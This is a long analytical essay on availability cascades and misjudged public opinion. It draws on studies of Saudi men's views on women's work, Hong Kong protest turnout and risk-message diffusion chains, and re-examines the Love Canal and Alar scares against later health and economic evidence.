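Misjudging other people's opinions can keep a common view hidden for a long time. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who gathered in groups of 30 from the same part of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters underestimated how many others in their group had agreed, although the average participant knew half the group.

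The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who had not heard the figure, 23% chose the app. Hearing it raised this share by 9 percentage points, and the rise came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, the men reported on their wives' search for work. Among the wives of men who had not heard the figure, 6% had applied for a job outside the home and 1% had interviewed for one. These shares were 10 and 5 percentage points higher among the wives of men who had heard it. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found jobs.

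The men may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and let half of them answer indirectly. These men read a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Only some lists included the statement about women's work, so the difference in the average count showed the share of men who agreed with it. Agreement was 80% with the indirect method and 82% with the direct question, so few men seem to have been pretending.

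The experiment is less clear about why the men acted. Hearing that most of their neighbours approved may have removed a fear of disapproval, or it may have persuaded some who had been opposed. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their opinions again afterwards, but they favour the first explanation because so many men already approved, and because the effect was the same size when they left out those who had been opposed. The men could have cleared up much of the confusion by talking to each other. In another survey, many said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who said so misjudged opinion the most.

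Listeners also learn less from public statements about sensitive subjects than from private ones. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared college students' private and public answers on social and political issues, and found that concern for their image made the two differ. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, reports that the public answers contained 30 to 50% less information than the private ones.

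### When more company means less action

People sometimes become less willing to act as others join, contrary to what threshold models assume. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied 1,234 university students in Hong Kong before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the others in the study they thought planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students that the true share was 17%.

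Students who had guessed too low now expected a bigger turnout, and their attendance fell by about 2 percentage points. Students who had guessed too high now expected a smaller turnout, and their attendance rose by about 6 points. These effects are large because only 3% of the students marched.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. A student may feel less needed if many others are going, or may fear that a large march will provoke a crackdown. Marching with a small crowd also proves one's commitment better. They expect this pattern mainly in long-running movements that demand rights from partly democratic governments. In a single protest that will either topple a dictator or be crushed, people are more likely to wait for others to join.

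Voicing a worry usually takes less effort than marching, and the main deterrent is often the risk of looking odd, which falls as others speak up. But as with marching, some people could still leave it to others. A scientist who sees that a thousand colleagues have signed a warning may decide that it doesn't need another name.

### People with no settled view

People can hide their real views and feign others only if they have views to begin with, and many may not. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the same Americans' answers to the same policy questions over two and four years. Many of the answers changed so erratically that they looked almost random, which suggested that the people giving them had no real opinion and made one up when interviewed.

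How common this is remains debatable. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), which used interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. A person can have a real attitude and still express it somewhat differently from one interview to the next.

Even so, the objection complicates the choice between hidden worry and feigned worry. Kuran and Sunstein themselves said that people may echo a popular sentiment when they are confused and undecided. In *Unleashed*, Sunstein (2018) argued that some social changes release preferences people had been concealing, but that changing norms can also create preferences nobody held before.

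In the model, a person with no view and no campaigners to please has b = 0 and a = 0, so their threshold is one half however much they care about reputation. Such people side with whichever view is voiced more often. If there are many of them, public opinion can swing a long way when the share of alarmed voices passes one half, and can swing back just as far.

In an anonymous poll taken after the swing, these people could easily look like lifelong worriers, since by then they may sincerely say that they are worried. Answers that the same people gave before the swing would be better evidence. If they said nothing in public but consistently reported worry in private, that would suggest they had been hiding it, whereas answers that changed from year to year would suggest they had no settled opinion to hide. The Saudi experiment gives some evidence that people who stay silent can hold firmer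 opinions than this. Men who had only learned what their neighbours thought were still acting differently months later, which would be surprising if they had made up their answers for the survey.

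## How campaigners and media start and sustain the loop

Feigned alarm sounds just like real alarm, so listeners can become alarmed by either. In Kuran and Sunstein's example, A and B say that Love Canal is dangerously contaminated. C isn't convinced, but agrees aloud to avoid seeming stupid or callous. D hears all three express alarm and, not knowing that C was pretending, becomes alarmed too. She would have felt safe if she had heard C's doubts.

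D's mistake can be large. Suppose, as in the herding example, that A, B and C each have one clue that is right 70% of the time. If all three had honestly reported alarming clues, the odds of danger would be nearly 13 to 1. But C's clue pointed to safety, which cancels out one of the others and leaves the odds at 7 to 3. D's alarm is sincere, even though C's feigned alarm helped produce it. When D voices her alarm, she makes it more awkward for the next doubter to disagree, which puts pressure on more people to feign alarm.

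D might suspect that some of her neighbours are exaggerating, but Kuran and Sunstein thought that people who suspect this can still give too much weight to what they hear.

### How doubts disappear

Reassuring talk becomes rarer as alarming talk spreads, a process Kuran and Sunstein called an unavailability cascade. They described a Love Canal resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. As sceptical neighbours and editorials become rarer, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious to everyone else. Eventually she joins in the alarm, and the remaining sceptics have one fewer ally.

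At this stage many people may still have doubts that they keep to themselves. Later, people who have never heard these doubts may not think of them, and eventually the doubts may not occur to anyone. This later change is hard to observe because people who have stopped doubting give pollsters the same answer as people who never doubted.

### From a trigger to a law

A cascade usually begins with a striking event, but the event has little effect unless enough people are already inclined to take it seriously. A cascade is also more likely if someone is ready to use the event. Kuran and Sunstein call such people or groups availability entrepreneurs, because they work to make a risk, or its absence, prominent in public discussion. They may be activists, such as Lois Gibbs at Love Canal or the Natural Resources Defense Council in the Alar scare, or officials, companies or journalists.

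Campaigners choose which incidents to publicise and what to compare them to. If they call a chemical spill "a new Love Canal", people who know nothing about the spill can immediately picture it. They often pass selected facts to selected reporters, who are under pressure to publish quickly. In one test, journalism students at the University of Tennessee sent newspapers a press release from an invented group opposed to "political correctness". Most papers ignored it, but many ran the story without checking it, and one added made-up details. Readers rarely have time to find out where a story came from, so they may mistake a campaigner's claim for a reporter's own finding.

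Politicians then respond to the coverage. In a pattern that Kuran and Sunstein considered common, a campaign group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings where the group testifies. The hearings make news, citizens write letters and call talk shows, and Congress passes a law. The law may give the group new occasions to raise the alarm.

Public concern can also influence what experts investigate. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 handled EDB, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were very worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that people also breathed in a significant amount of EDB from leaded petrol. As a result, the public heard about EDB in food and water but not in the air. An official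 study prompted by public fear may therefore seem to confirm that people were afraid of the right thing.

Kasperson and colleagues used the case to illustrate a framework they called the social amplification of risk. They compared scientists, agencies, reporters and groups of friends to amplifiers, each of which strengthens or weakens a signal before passing it on. The effects can spread far beyond the original danger. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%, and French producers suffered too. The framework covers more than an availability cascade does, since it includes economic damage and doesn't require people to copy each other. It is also less definite about how alarm spreads, and Kasperson and colleagues called it a fledgling framework, not yet a theory. More basically, they denied that there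 is a "true" risk which society then distorts, whereas Kuran and Sunstein measured public fear against scientific estimates and often found it excessive.

### Why some risks catch on

In 1996, deer caused about 500,000 car accidents in the United States, killing 100 people. Kuran and Sunstein thought most Americans still considered industrial waste dumps far more dangerous than deer, and they blamed news coverage. But reporters and campaigners cannot make people afraid of just anything.

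People find a risk less acceptable if it is new, poorly understood, involuntary or beyond their control, or if it threatens children or future generations. They also object more to risks that other people caused and to risks managed by institutions they distrust. Kuran and Sunstein listed fifteen such traits in a table, but they seem to have reversed two of them. They listed falling evenly on everyone as a trait that makes a risk less acceptable, though they wrote in the text that people pay special attention to risks that fall unequally. They also listed clear benefits as making a risk less acceptable.

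An event also causes more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that a train wreck can kill many people without causing much public concern, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause far more concern, because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. They also counted the resignation of officials "in conscience" as a powerful signal, since people may conclude that those who stayed are hiding something.

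The public's response also depends on what people would have to give up to reduce the risk. Reports about the dangers of driving and X-rays have changed behaviour very little, because everyone can see what doing without them would mean. It is much easier to demand the clean-up of a waste dump when millions of taxpayers will share the bill. Kuran and Sunstein argued that, for the same reason, sugar was unlikely to cause a scare in late twentieth-century America, while nuclear power could easily cause one.

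Timing can make the public more receptive to a claim. Kuran and Sunstein thought that Americans took the claim that pornography discriminates against women more seriously after the civil rights movement, which had taught them to see discrimination as a national problem.

These factors explain past scares better than they predict new ones. Almost any risk has a few of the fifteen traits, and nobody has said how much each one counts. Heavy coverage of a frightening danger also doesn't always change what people do. By the late 1980s, the American media had reported for years on the risk of AIDS from unprotected sex between men, but a significant share of gay men were still taking that risk. Kuran and Sunstein attributed this to sexual desire, group norms and people's ability to rationalise. They admitted they could not say exactly why some cases fit their theory better than others.

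### Campaigners for alarm and for calm

People who want the public to worry less use much the same methods. Environmental groups used the Exxon Valdez oil spill to argue for stricter safeguards. Oil and shipping companies typically respond to such campaigns by recalling earlier false alarms and advertising the greener parts of their business. Americans who want to limit damages awards talk about the customer who won millions over spilled hot coffee, and their opponents talk about badly injured people who got very little.

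Campaigners may also try to keep a memorable image from the public. In 1998, a group of Greek-Americans persuaded a famous actor to give up the lead role in a film about Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. They feared that a flattering portrait would make Americans friendlier to Turkey.

The side with more money and votes doesn't always win. A weaker side that picks the right incident at the right moment may start a cascade, and ordinary people then do most of the spreading. Someone who starts watching late may assume the winners were powerful all along.

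Kuran and Sunstein called such campaigners manipulative but thought that many, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say. An anti-nuclear activist whose friends all oppose nuclear power constantly hears about its dangers, and so is at least as exposed to the availability heuristic as the activist's audience. Campaigners with good motives can also spread errors. Suicides are no more common than usual around Christmas, but American suicide hotlines encouraged stories that they rise then, when people are more willing to donate. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that the hotlines might still save more lives than were lost because of the publicity.

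Sometimes only a campaign can bring a real problem into the open. When complaining about other people's smoke made a person look prissy, no one could safely be the first to complain, even if many were suffering. A campaigner who made complaining respectable would have helped them all. If a campaign is behind a public fear, or the campaigners stand to gain from it, that is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

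### What happens to a warning as people pass it on

Ordinary people also select alarming facts, as campaigners and reporters do. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tested how people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it face to face with the second person. The second person discussed it with the third, and so on.

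Most of the facts soon disappeared. Of the 30 pieces of information in one chain's first conversation, 13 reached the next conversation and only 3 reached the last, all distorted. People added seven new pieces along the way, two of which survived. Different chains ended up discussing different topics, such as breastfeeding or Greenpeace protests.

Alarming statements were more likely to be passed on than reassuring ones. According to the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of alarming statements fell to about 24% of its starting level between the first and tenth positions in the chain, compared with 11% for reassuring ones. Speakers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.25). Listeners' views in turn shifted towards the slant of what they heard.

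It is less clear whether listeners became more afraid. None of them knew anything about triclosan beforehand, so Moussaïd and colleagues first asked how dangerous they considered chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, then compared those answers with later ones about triclosan. On the fitted line, a listener who heard a message exactly as alarming as their earlier opinion ended up 14 points less worried than before on a 100-point scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence that messages became more alarming than that listeners became more afraid.

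Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated longer chains. They assumed that each person's opinion shifts part of the way towards the message they receive, and that the person then adjusts the message a little to fit their own opinion before passing it on. After 50 steps, most messages had become either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring. Even a neutral message became a warning if people were worried at the start, and a reassurance if they were calm. So retelling can hide a danger as well as exaggerate it, depending on what the group already thinks.

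Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether the effect is stronger for risks that people dread. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half about nuclear power and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read a balanced set of articles and wrote a message for the next person, who read it and wrote a new one. Of the statements that took a side, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains. To measure changes in worry more directly, Jagiello and Hills had people rate the danger of the same risk before and after they read a message. The ratings rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, with no clear difference between the topics.

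Jagiello and Hills concluded, on weak evidence, that messages about the dreaded risk, nuclear power, became negative faster than messages about food additives. Negativity rose significantly along the chain for nuclear power and not for food additives, but the difference between the two rises was not significant. Many participants had also heard about both subjects before, so years of earlier talk may explain some of the gap.

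After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches, each with its own sixth person. Both read the fifth person's message, but only one also read the original balanced articles. Those who read the articles distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% for those who did not, yet their messages were not significantly less negative. With so few chains, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, people can evidently get the facts right and keep choosing the frightening ones to pass on. Participants who already knew more about the subject wrote less negative messages, and what they read changed their opinions less.

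In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) found that people put under stress spread less alarm about a risk. They gave 146 people articles about triclosan and asked them to write to another person about it. Half of the participants first had to speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Their concern about triclosan rose by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 in the other group, and their messages were less negative. However, people who reported feeling more stressed tended to be more concerned. The stress in the experiment had nothing to do with triclosan, so people frightened by the danger itself might react differently.

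In these experiments, people learned about the risk from at most one other person. In a frightened town they would hear the same claim from many neighbours, and might count each repetition as new evidence. They could also look things up, ignore the subject or argue with a campaigner, and they would have a reputation among people they would meet again. Most importantly, talk in a chain never returns to the people who started it. The experiments support one part of the theory, that people select and slant what they pass on, but they don't test whether the loop sustains itself.

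### How cascades stop

A cascade can end when people learn about the risk for themselves. Kuran and Sunstein imagined a man who accidentally drinks a glass of water from Love Canal, stays healthy and decides that the danger was exaggerated. His health is poor evidence about a slow poison, but people do learn from such experiences. A report from a trusted source can also end a cascade, though reassurance seems to work less well than alarm. Kasperson and colleagues quoted the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, and doubted that even balanced coverage can undo the effect of a frightening message.

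A cascade also stops growing once everyone who could be frightened or pressured into speaking has spoken. Alarm may stay high for years afterwards, so steady poll numbers don't mean that people have calmed down.

Alarm may fade when people notice how it harms them. Residents who complain about a harmless waste site to please their neighbours may regret it when the government orders them to move. Alarm is most likely to fade this way when the people who raise it also bear the consequences. If taxpayers elsewhere pay, the residents have less reason to reconsider.

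A new scare may push an old one out of the news. Kasperson and colleagues noted that repeated stories about one risk draw attention away from others, which suggests that a scare could end even if nobody has learned anything reassuring. People might stop talking about the danger without changing their minds about it, and the next incident could quickly revive the old fear.

Opposing cascades can also meet. Kuran and Sunstein described how American lawyers divided over *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision on abortion. In some legal circles people lost standing for defending the decision, and in others for criticising it. Each group's opinion stopped spreading where it met the other's, but the pressure to agree continued inside each group.

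When one side has won completely, its view can outlast the evidence for it. A person who privately comes to doubt it would suffer for speaking up and could change little alone. Young people grow up hearing only the accepted version. In an informal survey that Sunstein helped run around 1998, law students in Chicago ranked abandoned waste sites high among social risks, although few experts would have agreed.

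But as in Kuran's account of revolutions, a small event can bring hidden doubts into the open, and the social pressure may even reverse. In the early 1970s, few Americans thought that other people's smoke could harm them, and those who asked a smoker to move risked an angry reply. By 1999, most considered it harmful, and smokers who denied it risked being shunned. Kuran and Sunstein thought that public opinion had changed much faster than the scientific evidence accumulated, and that many people had come to exaggerate the danger. But the danger was real, so people had also been wrong to dismiss it in the early 1970s.

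## Three American scares and what later evidence showed

Kuran and Sunstein's three main cases were Love Canal, Alar and TWA Flight 800. They believed that cascades had pushed governments and companies into costly action against risks that were tiny or imaginary. More evidence about all three cases has appeared since they wrote in 1999, and some of it is less reassuring than the evidence they had.

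### How Love Canal became a national emergency

In the 1890s William T. Love began digging a canal in Niagara Falls, New York, to supply cheap hydroelectric power, but abandoned it. From 1942 to 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled the trench with about 21,800 tons of waste containing at least 200 chemicals. It covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. According to *Toxic Tales*, a review of recent histories of pollution, the sale went ahead despite warnings about the waste. A primary school was soon built at the edge of the dump, and by 1972 houses bordered it too.

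Neighbours complained to officials about smells as early as the late 1950s. Heavy rain in 1976 and 1977 raised the water table and brought some of the buried waste to the surface. Local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health, and ran stories of burnt children and black sludge. Officials ordered tests, which found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. In early 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the results but said the levels were not threatening.

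In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read the frightening reports in the *Niagara Falls Gazette* and began taking a petition door to door. Residents held a meeting, and those who missed it heard about it from neighbours. The health department tried to calm people with test results but did not explain the numbers, and one mother of three sick children burst into tears when she saw them. Gibbs later recalled people everywhere "in little groups talking and wondering and worrying". Her memoir, which Kuran and Sunstein quote at length, is the best evidence in any of the three cases that people were alarming each other.

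Residents also learned from what officials did. In early August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and told people to stay out of their basements and not to eat anything from their gardens. He also proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs asked him what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt pregnant women and young children. This was a sensible question that residents could ask without a vivid memory or a frightened neighbour to prompt them. President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency within days. Governor Hugh Carey, who was running for re-election and had heard residents call him a murderer, agreed to move the 239 families closest to the canal at the state's expense.

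Gibbs urged residents to tell doctors and officials about every ailment, even an increase from three pimples to five. Reported illness would therefore have risen whether or not the chemicals were making anyone sick.

Within days of Carter's declaration, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to say people were exaggerating the danger, and Carey softened his language. Fear rose again in early 1979, when researchers told Congress that miscarriages, nervous breakdowns and urinary diseases were extremely common in the area. Other scientists discredited these findings two years later, but at the time anyone who questioned them risked fierce criticism and accusations of helping a cover-up.

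The most influential study came in 1980, when tests commissioned by the federal government found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked the result before other scientists had reviewed it, and in May the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, list the study's faults. It tested a small number of volunteers, the laboratory staff knew whose samples they were examining, and it had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether 11 out of 36 was unusual. A better study, published in 1984, compared residents with people from another neighbourhood in the same county and found no excess of abnormal chromosomes.

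That correction came too late to affect events. Soon after the leak, residents held two EPA officials hostage at the homeowners' association, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families. An expert panel that Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but it had little influence. In all, more than 900 families left in 1978 and 1980, according to *Love Canal*, a fact pack from the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, which Gibbs leads.

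Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste dumps. The EPA had started drafting such a law before Love Canal was in the news, but Kuran and Sunstein thought the publicity was crucial to its passage. In polls from that time, 80% of Americans wanted the federal government to act promptly. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. In *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, Greenstone and Gallagher put total spending by about 2005 at $30 billion in 2000 prices, when work was still unfinished at roughly half of the 1,500 sites.

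### What researchers later found among the residents

There is little reason to doubt that Love Canal was contaminated. From 1978, inspectors took more than 800 air samples from 400 houses and found the highest levels of two industrial chemicals in the houses nearest the dump. Researchers later tested stored blood from residents for eight chemicals and found three of them in most of the samples. Two of the three were more concentrated in people who had lived closest. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proven that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", had ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They relied on a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples that, in their account, found no contamination, but that is very unlikely to be true of the houses nearest the dump.

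They also wrote that follow-up studies by the state had found no abnormal health trends. Their source was a booklet on unfounded health scares by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group. It was a mistake to describe the evidence as uniformly reassuring, because the studies available by 1999 contradicted each other. Two from the 1980s had found more underweight babies in homes on wet ground, where chemicals might travel more easily, than in homes on dry ground. Two had reported high rates of birth defects. These studies were weak too, since wet ground is a crude guide to exposure and the reports of birth defects came from parents who had chosen to take part.

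The New York State Department of Health began a much larger follow-up in 1996. It traced 6,181 former residents whom it had interviewed, or whose parents it had interviewed, between 1978 and 1982. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues counted the deaths up to 1996 in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008) and the cancers in a 2009 article. The table compares the residents with people of the same age and sex in New York State outside New York City. A ratio of 1 means as many deaths or cancers as expected, and a range that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

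| Outcome, 1979–1996 | Ratio to expected number | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury or poisoning | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

Overall, former residents did not die or get cancer at higher rates than other people. They had more fatal heart attacks than people elsewhere in the state, but no more than others in Niagara County, so the dump was probably not the reason. The excess of deaths from injury is harder to explain. Among women, such deaths, which included car accidents, were almost twice as common as expected. Gensburg and colleagues could not rule out nervous system damage from the chemicals or psychological stress. If stress was the cause, some of the harm may have come from the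 fear and the upheaval of moving.

The bladder and kidney cancer figures have wide ranges, but that is not enough reason to dismiss them. Residents had 23 bladder cancers, compared with about 16 expected, and 12 kidney cancers, compared with about 8 expected. Other studies have linked both diseases to chemicals like those in the dump. The follow-up was too small to detect a moderate increase in any single cancer. It also missed cancers from before 1979 and included only about 60% of the people who had lived there in the 1960s. Half of the residents were still under 50 in 1996, and most cancers occur after that age.

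The clearest sign of harm concerns births. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) covers 1,799 babies born between 1960 and 1996 to 980 women from the area. While they lived near the canal, the women had significantly more premature babies than women elsewhere in the state. A smaller share of the children they conceived there were boys. Boys born between 1983 and 1996, after their mothers had moved away, had more birth defects than expected, although chance could explain that. The Sun Journal (2004) gave the preliminary rate of birth defects for boys and girls together as 3%, compared with 2% in the rest of upstate New York.

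Premature birth has many causes, and this kind of study cannot show that the chemicals were responsible. But panic is an unlikely explanation, because these women lived by the canal mostly before the 1978 alarm.

Gibbs's organisation attacked the state's work in a report of its own. *The Final White Wash at Love Canal* accused the health department of deliberately failing to assess the harm, but also cited the department's findings on birth defects and cancer as proof of serious effects. When the preliminary results appeared in 2004, Gibbs said that a lack of knowledge did not mean there was no harm: "It just means we can't find it." This was a fair point about so small a study, but the same argument could be made after any reassuring result, so someone who relies on it need never become less alarmed.

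### Evidence from other dumps

One neighbourhood has too few residents to settle whether toxic waste harms people who live near it. Superfund, the most expensive result of the Love Canal scare, made larger studies possible because researchers could compare places before and after a clean-up.

*Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) examined about 620,000 births near 154 sites in five states. People who live beside dumps tend to be poorer and to smoke more, which would skew a simple comparison with everyone else. The paper therefore measured how the health of babies born within two kilometres of a site changed after its clean-up, and subtracted the change among babies born two to five kilometres away. Before the clean-ups, about 12 in every 1,000 babies born close to a site had a birth defect. Afterwards the rate fell by 2 or 3 per 1,000 relative to babies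 born further away, a reduction of 20 to 25%.

Some of Currie and colleagues' other results are harder to explain. If waste causes birth defects, cleaning up the worst sites should help most, but the estimated reduction in defects was no larger at the third of sites that the EPA considered most dangerous. Infant deaths at those sites appeared to fall by 4.5 per 1,000 births, which they thought was too large because the average rate was 7.4. They also had no direct measure of people's exposure to the waste.

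*The Developmental Consequences of Superfund Sites* (Persico, Figlio and Roth, 2020) compared siblings born in Florida between 1994 and 2002, which removes many of the differences between families. Children whose mothers had lived near a site before its clean-up did substantially worse in cognition and behaviour than siblings who had avoided the exposure. An earlier version, *Inequality Before Birth* (Persico et al., 2016), reported that children conceived within a mile of an uncleaned site were 10 percentage points more likely than their later-born siblings to have a diagnosed cognitive disability. That effect is very large, and families can change in other ways between births, so it would be good to see it confirmed elsewhere.

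*Systematic literature review of reproductive outcome associated with residential proximity*, published in 2017, describes mixed results. One study it covers, conducted across 48 states in 1994, found no link between living within a mile of a Superfund site and birth defects, low birth weight or infant death. That study measured distances from the centre of each mother's postal district instead of from her home, so it could easily have missed an effect limited to a short distance.

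Economists have also tried to measure the benefits of clean-ups through house prices. Greenstone and Gallagher, in the 2005 version of their paper, compared areas around the first 400 sites chosen for Superfund with areas around 290 sites that narrowly missed selection. They detected no effect on prices and concluded that the benefits were far below the average cost of $43 million per clean-up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011), in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?*, found that prices rose by 19% within one kilometre of a cleaned site and by 6% within three. They thought the earlier study had missed this partly because it used the price of the typical house in a large district, whereas the houses nearest a dump are usually among the cheapest. The earlier study had also grouped sites that were only on the official list with sites the government had finished cleaning.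 Listing can lower prices, because buyers learn from it that a place is badly contaminated. Cassidy, Hill and Ma (2022), in *Who Benefits from Hazardous Waste Cleanups?*, found that clean-ups under a different federal law also produced local gains, concentrated among cheaper homes.

But house prices depend on what buyers believe, as Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins acknowledge, so they cannot show whether the waste was dangerous. If a cascade had made people afraid of a harmless dump, cleaning it up would still raise prices by ending the fear. The studies of infants are more useful for judging the danger, because a baby's health does not depend in the same way on what people believe.

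This research suggests that Kuran and Sunstein's description of Love Canal was too dismissive. Waste sites of this kind probably do some harm to babies born very close to them, and the evidence from Love Canal itself also suggests this. The evidence for cancer is much weaker, and the chromosome study that led to the second evacuation was worthless. Residents were probably right to worry, even though some of the claims that most frightened them were false.

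Kuran and Sunstein's second argument has held up better. They pointed out that smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year and that poor diet and lack of exercise killed 300,000, while governments spent little on either. Even if the people of Love Canal were in danger and Superfund prevented real harm, the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

A family in Niagara Falls is now having a similar argument with the state. The McKiernans live on 99th Street, which gave the school beside the old dump its name. Tests of their property found lead, the insecticide DDT and other contaminants, but government agencies said the results did not justify moving them (Ja'ciel, 2026, *State refuses to relocate Niagara Falls family as DEC plans more excavation*). In September the family said the chemicals were consistent with those of Love Canal (Simone, 2026, *Niagara Falls family says property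 tests show chemicals*). The state began another round of soil tests on 30 November, while the family accused it of stalling (Mroziak, 2026, *Niagara Falls family accuses state of stalling relocation as new tests begin*). Whether the family should move depends on how much lead is in the soil and how much contact they have with it, not on how closely the case resembles Love Canal.

### Alar

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees to make the fruit redder and stop it from dropping early. Regulators treated it as a pesticide, although it kills no pests (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Kuran and Sunstein seem to have missed this, because they wondered whether its replacements would work as well against pests. The main worry was UDMH, a substance that forms when Alar breaks down, for instance when a factory heats apples to make juice or sauce.

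The dispute over Alar was already several years old by 1989, when the scare begins in their account. The EPA proposed a ban in the mid-1980s but backed away, and in January 1986 it let Alar stay on the market. The manufacturer, Uniroyal, was pleased. A scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the campaign group that later set off the scare, objected that children ate more apple sauce and drank more apple juice than adults and so faced a far higher risk. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, the baby-food maker Gerber and the juice maker Mott's had stopped accepting treated apples by 1986. By 1989 Maine and Massachusetts had banned Alar on apples for baby food.

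The EPA had also resumed action against Alar before the public took much notice. Critics and defenders of the NRDC disagree about how firm that action was. ACSH says the agency ordered a phase-out on 1 February 1989, to finish by July 1990, whereas the NRDC says the EPA proposed a ban and failed to follow through.

Early in 1989 the NRDC published a report on 23 farm chemicals in children's food. A public relations firm had arranged for the television programme *60 Minutes* to break the story. The programme showed a skull and crossbones over a red apple and called Alar the most potent cause of cancer in the food supply. The campaigners acted as availability entrepreneurs. Their stated aim was to repeat the message in so many places that ordinary shoppers could not avoid it.

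Demand for apples collapsed. Shops took apples off their shelves, schools stopped serving them, and frightened parents telephoned doctors and poison centres. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the federal government set aside $15 million to buy surplus fruit. The growers eventually asked Uniroyal to withdraw Alar. In November 1989, EPA announced in a press release, *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses*, that it would approve the company's request to end all use on food.

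Watching *60 Minutes* was enough to frighten some parents, but others probably reacted to what people around them were doing. When a school takes apples off the menu, it may only be trying to avoid complaints, but parents can conclude that the school knows of a danger. Kuran and Sunstein made a similar argument, and added that officials would not have wanted to appear careless about children's lives. They gave no evidence of how many people had become alarmed in each way.

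### Why the estimates for Alar differed so much

The NRDC estimated that Alar would cause one case of cancer for every 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. Kuran and Sunstein contrasted this with the EPA's figure of one in 111,000 and a later figure of one in 250,000. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends the NRDC, cites a higher EPA estimate of the risk that looks much closer to the NRDC's.

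| Estimate | Chance of cancer | Cases per million exposed |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, 1989 | 1 in 4,200 | About 240 |
| EPA, as cited by HuffPost | 1 in 22,000 | 45 |
| EPA's first figure, as cited by Kuran and Sunstein | 1 in 111,000 | 9 |
| EPA's later figure, as cited by Kuran and Sunstein | 1 in 250,000 | 4 |

The NRDC's estimate was therefore about 5, 26 or 60 times the EPA's, depending on which EPA figure one uses. Kuran and Sunstein did not explain why their first figure is a fifth of the one in HuffPost. The two figures may cover different groups of people or different periods of exposure.

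The gap comes partly from a choice about whom to protect. The NRDC calculated the risk for young children, who eat a lot of fruit for their size and may be more sensitive to toxic chemicals. The EPA calculated it as if the whole population were adults. The EPA also relied on a 1977 survey of what Americans ate, while the NRDC used a newer but smaller one from 1985.

They also needed to know what share of apples growers had sprayed. The EPA had said 4%, but in May 1989 it admitted that the true share could be as high as 15%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*. If an estimate averages the risk over all apples, that correction alone could almost quadruple it. The EPA discovered the mistake during an investigation prompted by the public uproar, so in this respect the scare led to better information.

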